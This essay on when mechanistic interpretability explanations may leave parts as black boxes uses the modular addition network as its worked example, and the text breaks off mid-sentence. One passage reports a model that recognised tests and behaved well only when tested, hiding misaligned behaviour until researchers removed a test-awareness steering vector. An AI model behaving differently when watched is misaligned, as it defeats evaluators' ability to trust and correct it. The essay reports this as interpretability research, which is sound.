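# When a Mechanistic Explanation of a Neural Network May Stop

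## What a black box in an explanation is

A mechanistic explanation of a neural network describes how the network does something in terms of its parts, what each part does, and how they connect. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that produces these explanations, almost never explain every part; they work out some in detail and rely on the rest. A black box is a part whose input-output behaviour an explanation uses without explaining how the part produces it. A stopping rule is a criterion for when a part may stay a black box.

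Engineers leave black boxes in their work all the time. To find the total load on an aircraft wing, an engineer has to integrate the pressure over the wing's surface, and usually uses a library routine to do it. The engineer does not re-prove that the routine converges, meaning that its estimate approaches the true integral as it samples more points, and nobody faults the calculation for that. Now suppose a researcher is explaining how a small network adds numbers, and a layer partway through takes in waves and outputs waves of twice the frequency. May the researcher write "this layer doubles the frequency" and stop?

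Interpretability researchers have not agreed on what a black box in an explanation is, and they also lack agreed definitions for some of the terms they would need to describe one. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that they do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) likewise object that there is no shared definition of a valid interpretation.

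### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long calculation built from simple steps, mostly multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, and after that the weights stay fixed. The intermediate results, called activations, change with every input.

The smallest unit is a neuron. *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*, a research poster by Yip, Agrawal and Gross, shows a layer in which one neuron takes two inputs, x and y, and computes 0.530x − 1.135y + 0.253. A function called ReLU then keeps the result if it is positive and changes it to zero if it is negative. So the inputs x = 1, y = 0 give 0.783, while x = 0, y = 1 give −0.882, which ReLU changes to 0.

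Current language models are transformers, a design that keeps a list of numbers (a vector) for each position in the input. An embedding step first turns each word or symbol into a vector. Attention then moves information between positions: each position receives a blend of vectors computed at other positions, and in an ordinary transformer the input itself determines the proportions of the blend. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It applies a matrix of weights, then ReLU, then a second matrix, and adds the result to what was already there:

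$$x \;\to\; x + W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$$

A last matrix turns the final vector into logits, one score for each possible answer, and the highest score is the network's prediction.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, study a small transformer that takes two whole numbers a and b between 0 and 58 and returns the remainder when a + b is divided by 59. Its single attention layer gives each number a fixed weight of one half. This layer is followed by one MLP layer, which has 512 neurons in the network they examine most closely, and then by 59 output logits.

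Anyone with the file for such a network, whatever its size, can read every weight and compute every activation. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) acknowledge this in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, but report that neither they nor anyone they know feels that they grasp how the processing works. In the essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah, one of the founders of the field, compares the situation to having a compiled program without its source code. The weights correspond to the program's binary code and the network's architecture to the processor that runs it. Olah points out a limit of the analogy in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*: a programmer writes source code before compiling it, whereas training goes straight from an objective to a set of weights. Reverse-engineering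 a network therefore means working from the weights to something like source code, even though no source code ever existed.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) divides the work of explaining a network into three steps. Researchers decompose the network into components, describe what each component does, and validate the descriptions. A black box enters at the second step whenever researchers describe what a component does but not how it does it.

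### Three things people call a black box

In popular usage, "black box" refers to the whole network. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, recalls that for decades conventional wisdom held that models were inscrutable in this way. In an explanation, the phrase refers to a single part, and people use it for three different situations. The part may be unexamined, meaning that nobody has looked at it. It may be tested, meaning that someone has fed it inputs and recorded the outputs. Or it may be abridged, meaning that someone has worked out how it operates but left out the details to save space.

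A toy case shows how far apart these are. Take a part that receives one number x, in an explanation that needs it to return the absolute value |x|. If the part is unexamined, the only reason to believe that it does so is that the rest of the story requires it. A tester might try the 21 whole numbers from −10 to 10 and get |x| every time. A third researcher reads the weights and finds two neurons whose outputs add up to

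$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

which equals |x| for every number there is, since at least one of the two terms is always zero and the other supplies the size of x. That researcher may write "absolute value" and skip the algebra.

With a third neuron, the part could compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 2·ReLU(x − 10). All 21 tests would give the same results as before, because the extra neuron contributes nothing until x passes 10. But the part would return 8 at x = 12 and −10 at x = 30, where the absolute values are 12 and 30. Someone who only ran the tests could not tell the two versions apart, though anyone who read the weights would see the difference at once. The tests support a contract, which is a statement of what a part guarantees and for which inputs. Here the contract is "returns |x| for whole numbers from −10 to 10", so even applying it to 3.5 is an extrapolation.

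Something similar happened with CLIP, an image model trained to match pictures with the text that accompanied them on the internet. If someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that ordinary reliability testing had given no warning of this. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that responded to both images and text, which made the failure easy to explain and predict. This example shows that a model can do well on ordinary inputs and still have a serious flaw, though it doesn't show that looking inside always catches what testing misses.

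Testing is weak only when it is partial, though. The addition network has 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, which a computer can check in a moment. Earlier researchers established the frequency-doubling claim this way, by enumerating the layer's outputs for every input. Such a check is as good evidence of what the layer does as any reading of the weights could be. Yip and colleagues nevertheless call it a "null interpretation", because it gives no understanding of how the layer works inside. Researchers can therefore show that a part is safe to rely on without explaining how it works.

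An abridged part has a different advantage, which is that a doubtful reader can ask for the omitted details. Readers still depend on somebody having done the algebra correctly, but they can check it. Philosophers of science mostly accept this sort of omission. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Carl Craver, a leading defender of mechanistic explanation, accepts that an "ideally complete" explanation would often be very unwieldy and that scientists leave details out for legitimate practical reasons.

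Biology has names for some of these distinctions. Darden (2008), in *Mechanisms and Models*, calls a component black when neither it nor its function is known, gray when biologists know or conjecture the function but not what carries it out, and glass when good evidence supports an account of how it works. An unexamined part is a black box, and an abridged part is a glass box whose workings the explanation leaves out. The gray category is too broad here because it includes both functions that someone has only guessed and functions that someone has tested on every input.

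Darden also distinguishes a schema, whose abstract terms a biologist can fill in on request, from a sketch, which has gaps that nobody can fill yet. "DNA → RNA → protein" is a schema. An arrow looks the same whether the process it stands for is well understood or unknown, and so does a box marked "doubles the frequency". Readers can know how much to trust an arrow or box only if the author states whether the process is understood.

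### Depth, coverage and accuracy

People who call an explanation incomplete may be making any of three complaints. One is about depth, which is how far down the explanation goes. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe mechanisms nested inside mechanisms, and on their view no single level is the uniquely mechanistic one. For example, a biologist may treat the firing of a nerve cell as a simple event, or may explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, which can be explained further in turn. In the addition network, an explanation can stop at "the MLP layer doubles the frequency", or continue down to what each of the 512 neurons contributes, or to the individual weights.

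Coverage is how much of the network the explanation includes. The "x +" in the formula for an MLP layer above represents a path that carries the old vector around the layer unchanged. Yip and colleagues drop this path from their account of the logits because its contribution is small, which reduces the account's coverage but not its depth. An explanation that traced one neuron down to every weight and ignored the other 511 neurons would be deep but have low coverage.

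Accuracy, which interpretability researchers usually call faithfulness, is how closely the explanation matches what the network computes. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish two kinds. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it yields the same outputs as the network. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. An explanation of the addition network could get all 3,481 sums right and still be entirely wrong about how the network computes them. Both kinds are matters of degree, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that the degree depends on the precision required and the metric used to measure it.

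*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a completeness test, a common check on an explanation's coverage. The researcher replaces every internal variable outside the explanation with values drawn from some baseline. If the behaviour survives, the omitted variables were not needed for it. Everything inside the explanation, including any black boxes, still runs as before, so an explanation can pass even if the researcher understands none of the parts it covers.

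Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, build the separation into a formal framework. They call an interpretation complete when every component has a human-understandable explanation, and they concede that interpretations are partial in practice. For accuracy they ask whether one could rebuild each explained component from its description alone. If f is what the component really computes and f* is the function rebuilt from the description, the requirement is

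$$d(f, f^{*}) \le \epsilon$$

for some measure of distance d and some tolerance ε that the user picks. This rules out describing a layer merely as "a mathematical function", which they call valid but trivial, since nobody could rebuild the layer from those words. A complete table of the layer's outputs, however, passes with an error of zero. What counts against the table in their framework is its length: among explanations that are accurate enough, they prefer the one with the shortest description.

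### The full trace and the lookup table

Two explanations are available for any network with finitely many inputs, however little anyone understands it. One is the full trace, a record of every operation the network performs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the trace of a single input the "straightforward explanation", and note that it is a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. In the addition network, the step from 512 neurons to 59 logits alone takes 512 × 59 = 30,208 multiplications per input (if the last two matrices are merged), or about 105 million for all 3,481 inputs. Every line of the record is correct, but someone who read all of it would still be unable to explain how the network adds. Sun and Toneva's formal theory includes the same degenerate case. In it, a circuit, the part of a network responsible for some behaviour, always counts as an interpretation of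 itself, though not a useful one.

The other is the lookup table, which has 3,481 rows, each with two numbers and an answer. It is much shorter than the trace but contains no mechanism. Different mechanisms can produce the same table, as Sun and Toneva demonstrated with six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the list and compare it with the right order, and the other two detect duplicates by counting. They built each procedure into a transformer and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were more than 96 per cent accurate, so their tables would look nearly alike, and a reader could not tell from a table whether a network sorts or counts.

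Shortening the table does not solve this problem. Lillicrap and Kording give the example of noughts and crosses, which has 255,168 possible games but needs only three rules for a player never to lose. The rule "add the two numbers and take the remainder on division by 59" compresses 3,481 rows just as well, but it describes the task, so it would fit any network that had learned the task by any method. For large networks, the table would be too big to write out anyway. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs that are only ten fragments long.

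Useful explanations lie somewhere between the trace and the table, but Lillicrap and Kording doubt that they always exist. A network that has absorbed many unrelated facts about the world may have no short description that still works, in which case stopping anywhere would leave out something that matters. Strict definitions don't help find a stopping point either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a mechanistic explanation to give a continuous causal chain with no unexplained gaps. Read literally, this requirement would forbid black boxes and push every explanation towards the trace, which they themselves find unilluminating.

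The trace and the table both describe the outputs without error and include everything the network contributes to them, so accuracy and coverage cannot determine when an explanation may stop. A stopping rule needs another criterion, such as the explanation's purpose, its length, or the evidence for the parts left as black boxes.

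## Proposed rules for where an explanation may stop

Biologists faced this problem long before interpretability researchers did, since no biologist explains memory or digestion all the way down to particle physics. Much of the thinking about stopping rules therefore comes from philosophers who studied biology. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) is the starting point for much of the later debate. It defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce some change. On this account, a complete description runs from the starting conditions to the end result without gaps. If a mechanism goes A → B → C and nobody can name the activity by which B leads to C, the explanation is incomplete. But Machamer, Darden and Craver also expect every explanation to end in parts that nobody in the field tries to explain further.

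### Stopping at what the field takes as basic

Machamer and colleagues call this "bottoming out". One example is the channel that lets sodium into a nerve cell. A change in voltage repels the positive charges on a corkscrew-shaped piece of protein, which turns, and a pore opens that sodium ions move through. A neurobiologist giving this explanation doesn't also explain why like charges repel. In 1999, neurobiologists and molecular biologists bottomed out in molecules and ions and a few of their activities, such as fitting together, attracting, bonding and diffusing. They seldom went down to quantum mechanics, though Machamer and colleagues allow that some problem might require it and that the stopping point can change.

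The rule fits what scientists do. Stopping there is also usually safe, because another field accounts for what the explanation leaves out. A biologist can take chemical bonds for granted, for example, because chemists have already explained them.

Some words only look like stopping points of this kind. In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver uses "filler terms" for words such as "encode", "process" and "represent" when they mark a place in a mechanism without specifying what happens there. A filler term is harmless if its author flags it as a gap, or if readers could replace it with something the field already understands, as biologists can with "coding" in DNA. It does damage when people forget that it was provisional and so think they understand something they don't.

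Craver's main case shows how precise a model can be with a gap in the middle of it. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published an equation for the current across a nerve cell's membrane during a nerve impulse:

$$I = C_M\frac{dV}{dt} + G_K n^4 (V - V_K) + G_{Na}\, m^3 h\,(V - V_{Na}) + G_l (V - V_l)$$

The first term is the current that charges the membrane, and the other three are the currents of potassium, sodium and the remaining ions. One can derive the impulse's shape, speed, threshold and other properties from this equation. The quantities n, m and h govern how easily the ions get through, and Hodgkin and Huxley chose the equations for these quantities to fit the measurements. They pictured three particles that must move into place and a fourth that must stay out of the way before sodium can pass (hence m³h). But they wrote that the success of the equations was no evidence for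 this picture, and that quite different equations would probably have predicted just as well.

For years afterwards, "channel" was a filler term. Between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists at the annual meetings of the Biophysical Society asked anyone who used the word to state first that it implied no mechanism. Biochemists later isolated the channel proteins and learned how they open and close. In Craver's view, scientists had modelled the impulse but did not explain it until they made these discoveries.

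"Doubles the frequency" is in much the same position as "channel" was in 1965. Researchers know what the layer does on every input, but they have no familiar mechanism to replace the phrase with.

An exchange about cars shows a further difficulty in applying the rule to networks. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, wrote that he wanted a basic understanding of combustion engines, not a description of every plate and cable in a Toyota Corolla. Someone replied by asking what a seventeenth-century scholar would need to know to follow an account of the car. The scholar would have to learn that a spark jumps between two pieces of metal held close together, and that petrol ignites and expands. With those two building blocks, a complete frame-by-frame description would eventually convince the scholar that the car could move as it does, and the only remaining task would be to hold the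 whole account in one mind. The respondent added that we already have the building blocks for neural networks, which are floating-point operations, the arithmetic that computers perform on rounded numbers.

The reply is correct that networks have an uncontroversial floor, so an explanation of a network doesn't have to end in a mystery, as biologists' explanations of heredity once did. But an explanation that goes down to that floor is the full trace, and Bushnaq was asking for one at the higher level of pistons and sparks. Biologists learn in training which intermediate levels their field accepts, but interpretability researchers have not settled on one, and Williams and colleagues note that people often describe the field as "pre-paradigmatic".

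Franklin-Hall, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, criticizes the rule even for fields that agree on where to stop. She grants that accepted practice is a reasonable place to begin. But she calls it "philosophically deflationary" as an answer to which parts a good explanation should use, because it only reports that good explanations are the ones competent scientists offer. She compares it to a cynic's definition of species as whatever groups taxonomists recognise as species. A defender could answer that a field doesn't choose where to stop freely, because failed predictions sometimes force scientists to look further down. This answer is reasonable for molecular biology, where explanations that stop at chemical bonds have had decades in which to fail, but much weaker for a field that has existed under its present name for only a few years.

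### Stopping when more detail makes no difference

A detail can be real, and even causal, without mattering to what someone wants explained. Take the two-neuron part that returns the absolute value of x. Double the weight going into the first neuron and halve the weight coming out of it, and the part computes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

which is still |x| for every x. So an explanation of why the part returns |x| has no business mentioning whether the first weight is 1 or 2. It should mention that the weights in and out of that neuron multiply to one, because changing their product would change the output.

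Michael Strevens's *Depth* builds a theory of explanation on this kind of pruning. The explainer starts with causes that together entail the behaviour, then removes details or makes them vaguer as long as what remains still entails it. The details that are left are the difference-makers. Strevens also allows an explanation to treat a part as a black box, provided the question takes that part's behaviour as given.

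Two of the most successful explanations in biology left out a mechanism in this way. *History of Science, Black-Boxing Style* recounts how Darwin explained the distribution of organisms and traits across the globe, and Mendel founded genetics, while both set aside the question of how inheritance physically works. But Darwin's theory depended on that mechanism more than it seemed to. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin pointed out that if offspring blend their parents' traits, a rare new advantage would shrink to a half, a quarter and an eighth over three generations, too fast for selection to preserve it. The assumption that offspring resemble their parents was true but too imprecise to support Darwin's theory, and biologists only saw this when someone asked how inheritance might work.

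James Woodward, a philosopher of causation, has stated the condition more exactly. Given a higher-level description of a part, the lower-level details are irrelevant if varying them in any way that still fits the description leaves the outcome unchanged.

For a part of a neural network, this condition can be almost too easy to meet. The rest of the network receives only the part's output, so if a description gives the exact output for every input, nothing else about the part can affect the network's answer. This is true of the MLP layer in the addition network, but also of the whole network when the description is a lookup table. A researcher who used only this condition, and asked only about answers, could treat the whole network as a single black box.

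An approximate description of a layer, such as "doubles the frequency", doesn't determine the layer's output exactly, so the test is whether every layer that fits the description would lead the network to the same answer. Suppose that for some sum the correct answer has a logit of 5.0 and the runner-up has 4.7. If every layer that fits the description would give logits within 0.1 of these, the gap can shrink from 0.3 to 0.1, but the correct answer still wins. If each logit could move by 0.2, the runner-up could reach 4.9 while the correct answer fell to 4.8. The description would then have left out something that matters, and the researcher would have to examine how the layer works internally or describe its output more precisely.

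The other way to avoid treating the whole network as a black box is to require an explanation to do more than give the network's outputs. Hitchcock and Woodward, in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, treat explanatory depth as a matter of degree. A generalisation gives deeper explanations if it holds under a wider range of changes. Their example of a shallow one is an equation fitted to data on plant height, water and fertiliser, which explains a little but breaks down easily. The lookup table for the addition network is shallower still, because it can't be used to predict what would happen if fifty neurons were deleted. A good account of the neurons would help with that prediction.

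Some philosophers dispute this measure. Imbert (2013) argues that adding irrelevant facts to an explanation can make it deeper in Woodward's sense. In *Explanatory Depth*, Weslake (2010) argues that explanations outside fundamental physics can be deeper than those within it. If Weslake is right, a researcher may make an explanation worse by going down a level.

Critics have accused mechanists of believing that more detail always makes an explanation better. Craver and the philosopher David Kaplan answer that only relevant detail improves an explanation, and that relevance depends on a contrast, meaning the alternative someone has in mind. The contrast in "Why does the network answer 12 to 30 + 41, and not 13?" calls for different details from the one in "Why does it still answer 12 after someone has deleted fifty neurons?" This rule excludes irrelevant detail, but it doesn't limit how many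 levels down an explanation must go. If the neurons are relevant to what the layer does, and the weights are relevant to what the neurons do, there is more relevant detail to add at each level until the researcher reaches the lowest one.

Franklin-Hall calls this the stop problem, and I think it is fair to say that it

 remains open. Mechanists hold that treating a whole system as a black box explains nothing, and that one should open it and describe its parts. They then deny that opening the parts would improve the explanation further. If the first opening helped, she asks, why wouldn't the second? She adds that they have not managed to define the right parts or levels either. One of her examples divides a nerve cell into four arbitrary chunks from end to end, each of which changes the state of the next. Craver's test for a genuine component is that interfering with the part changes what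 the whole does, and that setting off the whole changes what the part does. The quarter-neurons pass. So, presumably, would four arbitrary blocks of 128 neurons in the addition network's MLP layer, which nobody would accept as an explanation of anything.

Franklin-Hall regards difference-making as the mechanists' most promising response to the stop problem, though she has criticised it in other work. It does at least give researchers something to check. In *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, Baetu (2015) complains that philosophers demand complete mechanisms without specifying how to demonstrate completeness, and he proposes using simulation. If a mathematical model with only the listed factors reproduces the behaviour, those factors suffice for it. Interpretability researchers can run such simulations far more easily than biologists can, but a simulation covers only the behaviours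 its designers thought to include.

### Stopping when the parts are simple

Daniel Dennett and Robert Cummins, both philosophers of mind, start from the capacity that needs explaining. A researcher breaks it into simpler capacities, breaks those down in turn, and stops when a trivial machine could do each remaining task. This rule prevents circular explanations. Explaining the addition network in terms of looking things up, multiplying and discarding negative numbers makes progress, whereas pointing to an "adding module" does not, because the module has the very ability that needs explaining.

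Craver accepts this as a useful first description of how such explanations work, but objects that it doesn't distinguish how a system might work from how it does work. A person can multiply with two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, and each step is simple, yet most people don't multiply that way. Craver finds Cummins inconsistent on this point, because Cummins sometimes writes as if any sequence of steps from input to output would explain a capacity, but in a later work insists that the steps must end in real neurological mechanisms. With that requirement, the objection is much weaker. The requirement is also easier to enforce in a neural network than in a brain, because a researcher can compare each proposed step with the activations.

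A harder problem is that simple parts can combine into something nobody understands. A list of what each neuron in the MLP layer does would satisfy the rule as stated, since every entry is trivial arithmetic, but like the full trace, it would not help a reader understand why the frequency doubles. Cummins held that an analysis is more interesting when the parts are much less sophisticated than the whole and their organisation accounts for much of what the whole does. But then the organisation is what needs explaining, and a researcher can't judge from the simplicity of the parts when that explanation is complete.

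Short labels cause a related mistake. Doubling a frequency sounds simple, and for a mathematician it is, because squaring a wave does it:

$$\cos^2 t = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \cos 2t).$$

However, the layer has no squaring operation. Simplicity has to depend on the operations available to the network, and a description that is simple in the reader's mathematics may leave out most of the network's computation.

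### Stopping when the purpose is served

All of these rules apply regardless of the explanation's purpose. Williams and colleagues think this is a mistake, because the right level of explanation depends on whether a researcher wants to control outputs, understand generalisation or detect deception.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) presents the most prominent version of this view. It explains why the company's mechanistic interpretability team turned away from complete reverse-engineering. The team now starts from a goal connected with making advanced AI go well, which it calls a North Star, and picks a proxy task that can be measured on today's models and tracks progress towards that goal. It tries the simplest methods first, adds complicated ones only when those fail, and can stop seeking further understanding when the task is done.

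Their motivating example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector (a list of numbers that shifts a model's activations in some direction) associated with awareness of being tested, and the misaligned behaviour returned at a rate of about 8 per cent. They had derived the best vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and had only a very incomplete idea of what was going on inside the model, but this limited understanding was enough to repair the test.

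Google DeepMind also describes what happens without such a purpose. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features that people can hopefully recognise. Researchers compared versions of the autoencoders by their error in reconstructing the activations. The error went down but never reached zero, and nobody could say how low it needed to be or what a given error meant for understanding the network. The team learned more from proxy tasks, such as building classifiers on these features. The classifiers mostly failed to generalise better than ordinary ones, but the features did help researchers discover things they hadn't been looking for.

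A method may do well on a proxy without achieving the goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions of lying. It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. The team's answer is to keep looking for flaws in its proxies and to replace any that stop tracking the goal. This is sensible, but someone has to suspect the failure first. The CLIP researchers, for example, would have needed to think of sticking a label on an apple.

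In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the older aim of fully understanding how networks work. He compares full understanding to debugging a program with a proper debugger instead of printing a few values. A debugger can reveal at once several wrong assumptions that the programmer didn't know about. Gao also argues that if nobody knows why a safety method works, nobody knows when it will stop working, and future systems will probably differ a great deal from present ones.

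Gao concedes that he has no precise definition of full understanding, but he doesn't think the field needs one yet. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures researchers can devise, so researchers can make progress by passing gradually stricter ones. He points out that circuits from weight-sparse networks, which are trained to have few connections, are much simpler than the circuits researchers were finding in 2022. The ambitious camp was still active in June 2026, when its members published a retrospective on a workshop about applying statistical physics to the problem.

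A commenter under Gao's post doubted that the goal makes sense. No human can hold all the detail of a large model in mind, so the commenter suggested that full understanding might mean being able to answer any particular question, given enough time. But to answer even one question with certainty, a researcher would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer, which again requires accounting for all the detail. A weaker goal is to give answers that are much more reliable than those of the pragmatists. The commenter has become less hopeful about this because of phenomena such as self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate when a researcher removes an earlier one and so disguise what the earlier part did. The commenter also questioned whether work with this weaker goal should still be called ambitious.

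This objection applies to any black box, including one that a pragmatist leaves unexplained. A contract for one layer rules out surprises only from that layer, and only on the inputs the contract covers. An exhaustive check settles the matter for the addition network, but nobody can run one on a language model. In a companion post, Google DeepMind researchers respond by choosing questions that don't require certainty. They think interpretability is good at qualitative insight but weak at being complete or precise, so they would rather gather evidence about why a model did one particular bad thing than try to prove that it will never do anything bad.

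Other commenters thought that this gives up too much. One argued that using an interpretability signal to correct a model also pushes the model toward computation the signal doesn't detect, and that deeper understanding might hold up longer under this pressure. Another, a mathematician, asked whether researchers might find a valid explanation for every small region of the data but none for the whole. They could then have a contract for every input without a single mechanism that accounts for all the contracts.

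### Grading explanations

Researchers who disagree about when to stop might still agree on which of two explanations is better. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) cite a case in which two groups published apparently valid but incompatible mechanisms for the same model. To choose between such explanations, they propose a list of explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They draw the list from several traditions in the philosophy of science and give the most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness (success on data that nobody had when the explanation was devised) and being hard to vary.

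Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation E hard to vary if no small edit would increase

$$hv(E) = \log \mathrm{Acc}(E) - k(E),$$

where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the observed data and k(E) is its complexity. The absolute-value part shows how this works. Suppose that "returns |x|" takes 20 bits to write down, and that the rival account with a third neuron, which subtracts 2·ReLU(x − 10), takes 35. Both predict all 21 tests from −10 to 10 with certainty, so the logarithm is zero for both, and they score −20 and −35. The simpler account wins. If someone then tests x = 12 and gets 8, the simpler account has given probability zero to something that happened, and its score falls to minus infinity. The virtues favoured the wrong account until somebody tested outside the old range. That is no fault in the framework, which promises only a better chance of truth, but it means that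 a good grade can't replace a check of the contract.

They also grade four methods. Grouping a network's inputs into clusters does badly because it gives no causal mechanism. Sparse autoencoders are too easy to adjust, since a researcher can always add features. Circuits do well on causal structure but poorly on unification, because researchers usually explain one behaviour at a time and seldom connect the results. Compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a guarantee about the network's performance, score best overall.

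Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the framework lacks an agreed measure of simplicity, and the choice of measure greatly affects whether a black box counts as simple. If simplicity means naming few entities, a layer of 512 neurons can count as one entity, a weakness they warn about. If simplicity means a short description, the length depends on what the reader already knows, and a black box takes little description once its contents are common knowledge in the field. The stopping point then depends on what the field already accepts, as it does in bottoming out. Two more specific proposals avoid the choice by fixing a measure. Compact proofs measure the computation needed to check a guarantee, and surprise accounting counts bits.

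### What the rules imply for one unopened layer

Suppose a researcher has explained the rest of the addition network, checked the MLP layer's output on every input, and wants to write "this layer doubles the frequency" and stop there.

If an explanation may stop only at what the field takes as basic, a researcher who has reached "frequency doubling by a ReLU layer" should continue. Multiplication and ReLU are basic, but frequency doubling by a ReLU layer is not, and the phrase remains a filler term until someone supplies a mechanism that other researchers recognise. After that, later authors could stop at the same phrase, as biologists now can with "channel".

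A researcher who asks only for difference-makers may stop at a description that always preserves the winning logit, if the question is why the network gives the answers it gives. That description is no longer enough if the question changes to what would happen after damage to the layer, or after retraining with a different number of neurons.

Dennett and Cummins would have the researcher analyze the inside of the MLP layer. It is the only place in this network where the two numbers can combine other than by vector addition, so an explanation that treats the layer as a single unit has simplified the easy parts but not the difficult one.

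For a pragmatist, whether to look inside the layer depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who needs to predict this network's answers doesn't have to look inside, and could even discard the explanation and keep the table of answers. Someone who hopes to learn a method that will work on networks too large to enumerate does have to, because an exhaustive check won't be possible on those networks. Gao would want to look inside the layer in either case.

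## The modular addition network and its unopened layer

Addition modulo p means adding two numbers, dividing by p and keeping the remainder. On a clock, where p = 12, three hours after ten is one. Interpretability researchers like the task because they can check a network on every possible input, and because networks solve it in a way that nobody programmed. In 2023 two groups published step-by-step accounts of how small transformers do it. Both described the inputs and outputs of the MLP layer, but neither explained why the layer turns those inputs into those outputs.

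### The clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. After roughly 10,000 passes through these examples, it also began to answer the other pairs correctly.

The network first places each number a on a circle at the angle ka, so its point is (cos ka, sin ka). Here k is a whole number times 2π/113, and that whole number is called the frequency. At frequency 14, going from a to a + 1 moves the point 14/113 of the way round. The network uses five circles at once, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

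On each circle the network then adds the two angles. It can do this with the standard identities

$$\cos k(a+b) = \cos ka\cos kb - \sin ka\sin kb,$$
$$\sin k(a+b) = \sin ka\cos kb + \cos ka\sin kb.$$

The last step gives every possible answer c a score:

$$\cos k(a+b-c) = \cos k(a+b)\cos kc + \sin k(a+b)\sin kc.$$

The score is 1 when c is the right answer and lower otherwise. Since cos kc and sin kc are fixed numbers for each c, a matrix of weights can compute the score. The logit for c is a weighted sum of these scores over all the circles, which completes the procedure called the clock algorithm.

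A single circle would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With p = 59 and frequency 12, an answer that is five too large moves the hand by 60/59 of a full turn, almost back to where it started, so it scores 0.99 against 1 for the right answer. At frequencies 18, 21 and 22, the same wrong answer scores −0.99, 0.19 and 0.66. With equal weights, its four scores add up to about 0.85, while the right answer's add up to 4.

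The evidence for most of this is good. A sum of five cosines of the predicted form accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits makes the network clearly worse, while removing every frequency except those five makes it slightly better.

The middle step is hard to explain because it needs products such as cos ka cos kb, and nothing in an MLP layer multiplies two inputs together. Nanda and colleagues recorded the output of each of the 512 neurons and fitted it with a polynomial of degree two in sines and cosines. For 433 neurons, a polynomial using a single frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. When they replaced those neurons with their polynomials, the loss (the quantity that training minimises) rose by only 3 per cent and the accuracy did not change. So the layer's output does contain the products,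 but a polynomial fitted to a neuron's output doesn't explain how ReLU produced that output.

Later researchers disagree about which layer does the multiplying. Nanda and colleagues attribute it to the attention and MLP layers together. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) attributes it to attention, which can multiply because it blends vectors in proportions that depend on the input. Yip and colleagues place it in the MLP layer.

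The account was still useful. Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, so they could measure how much its performance depended on them at earlier stages of training. They found that the circuit had formed gradually, well before the network started to get unseen pairs right. They didn't need to know how the neurons multiply to find this out. Reviewers still treat the matter as settled. *Understanding AI from the Inside (2026)* says the analysis "recovers the learned algorithm" and identifies that algorithm with the trigonometric identities.

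### The pizza

Zhong and colleagues trained the addition network discussed in earlier sections to add modulo 59. They fixed its attention proportions so that attention could only add the two points together, not multiply. The network still learned the task and still put the numbers on circles.

What reaches the MLP layer is now the midpoint between the two numbers' points:

$$\tfrac12(\cos ka+\cos kb,\ \sin ka+\sin kb) = \cos\tfrac{k(a-b)}{2}\,\left(\cos\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

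All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. The network therefore has to work out which line, or which thin pair of opposite slices, the midpoint is in, and this gave the pizza algorithm its name. The midpoint lies at the angle k(a + b)/2, half of what the last step needs. If the factor in front is negative, it lies on the other side of the centre, half a turn away. Doubling the angle solves both problems, since half a turn becomes a full turn. According to Zhong and colleagues, the MLP layer puts out

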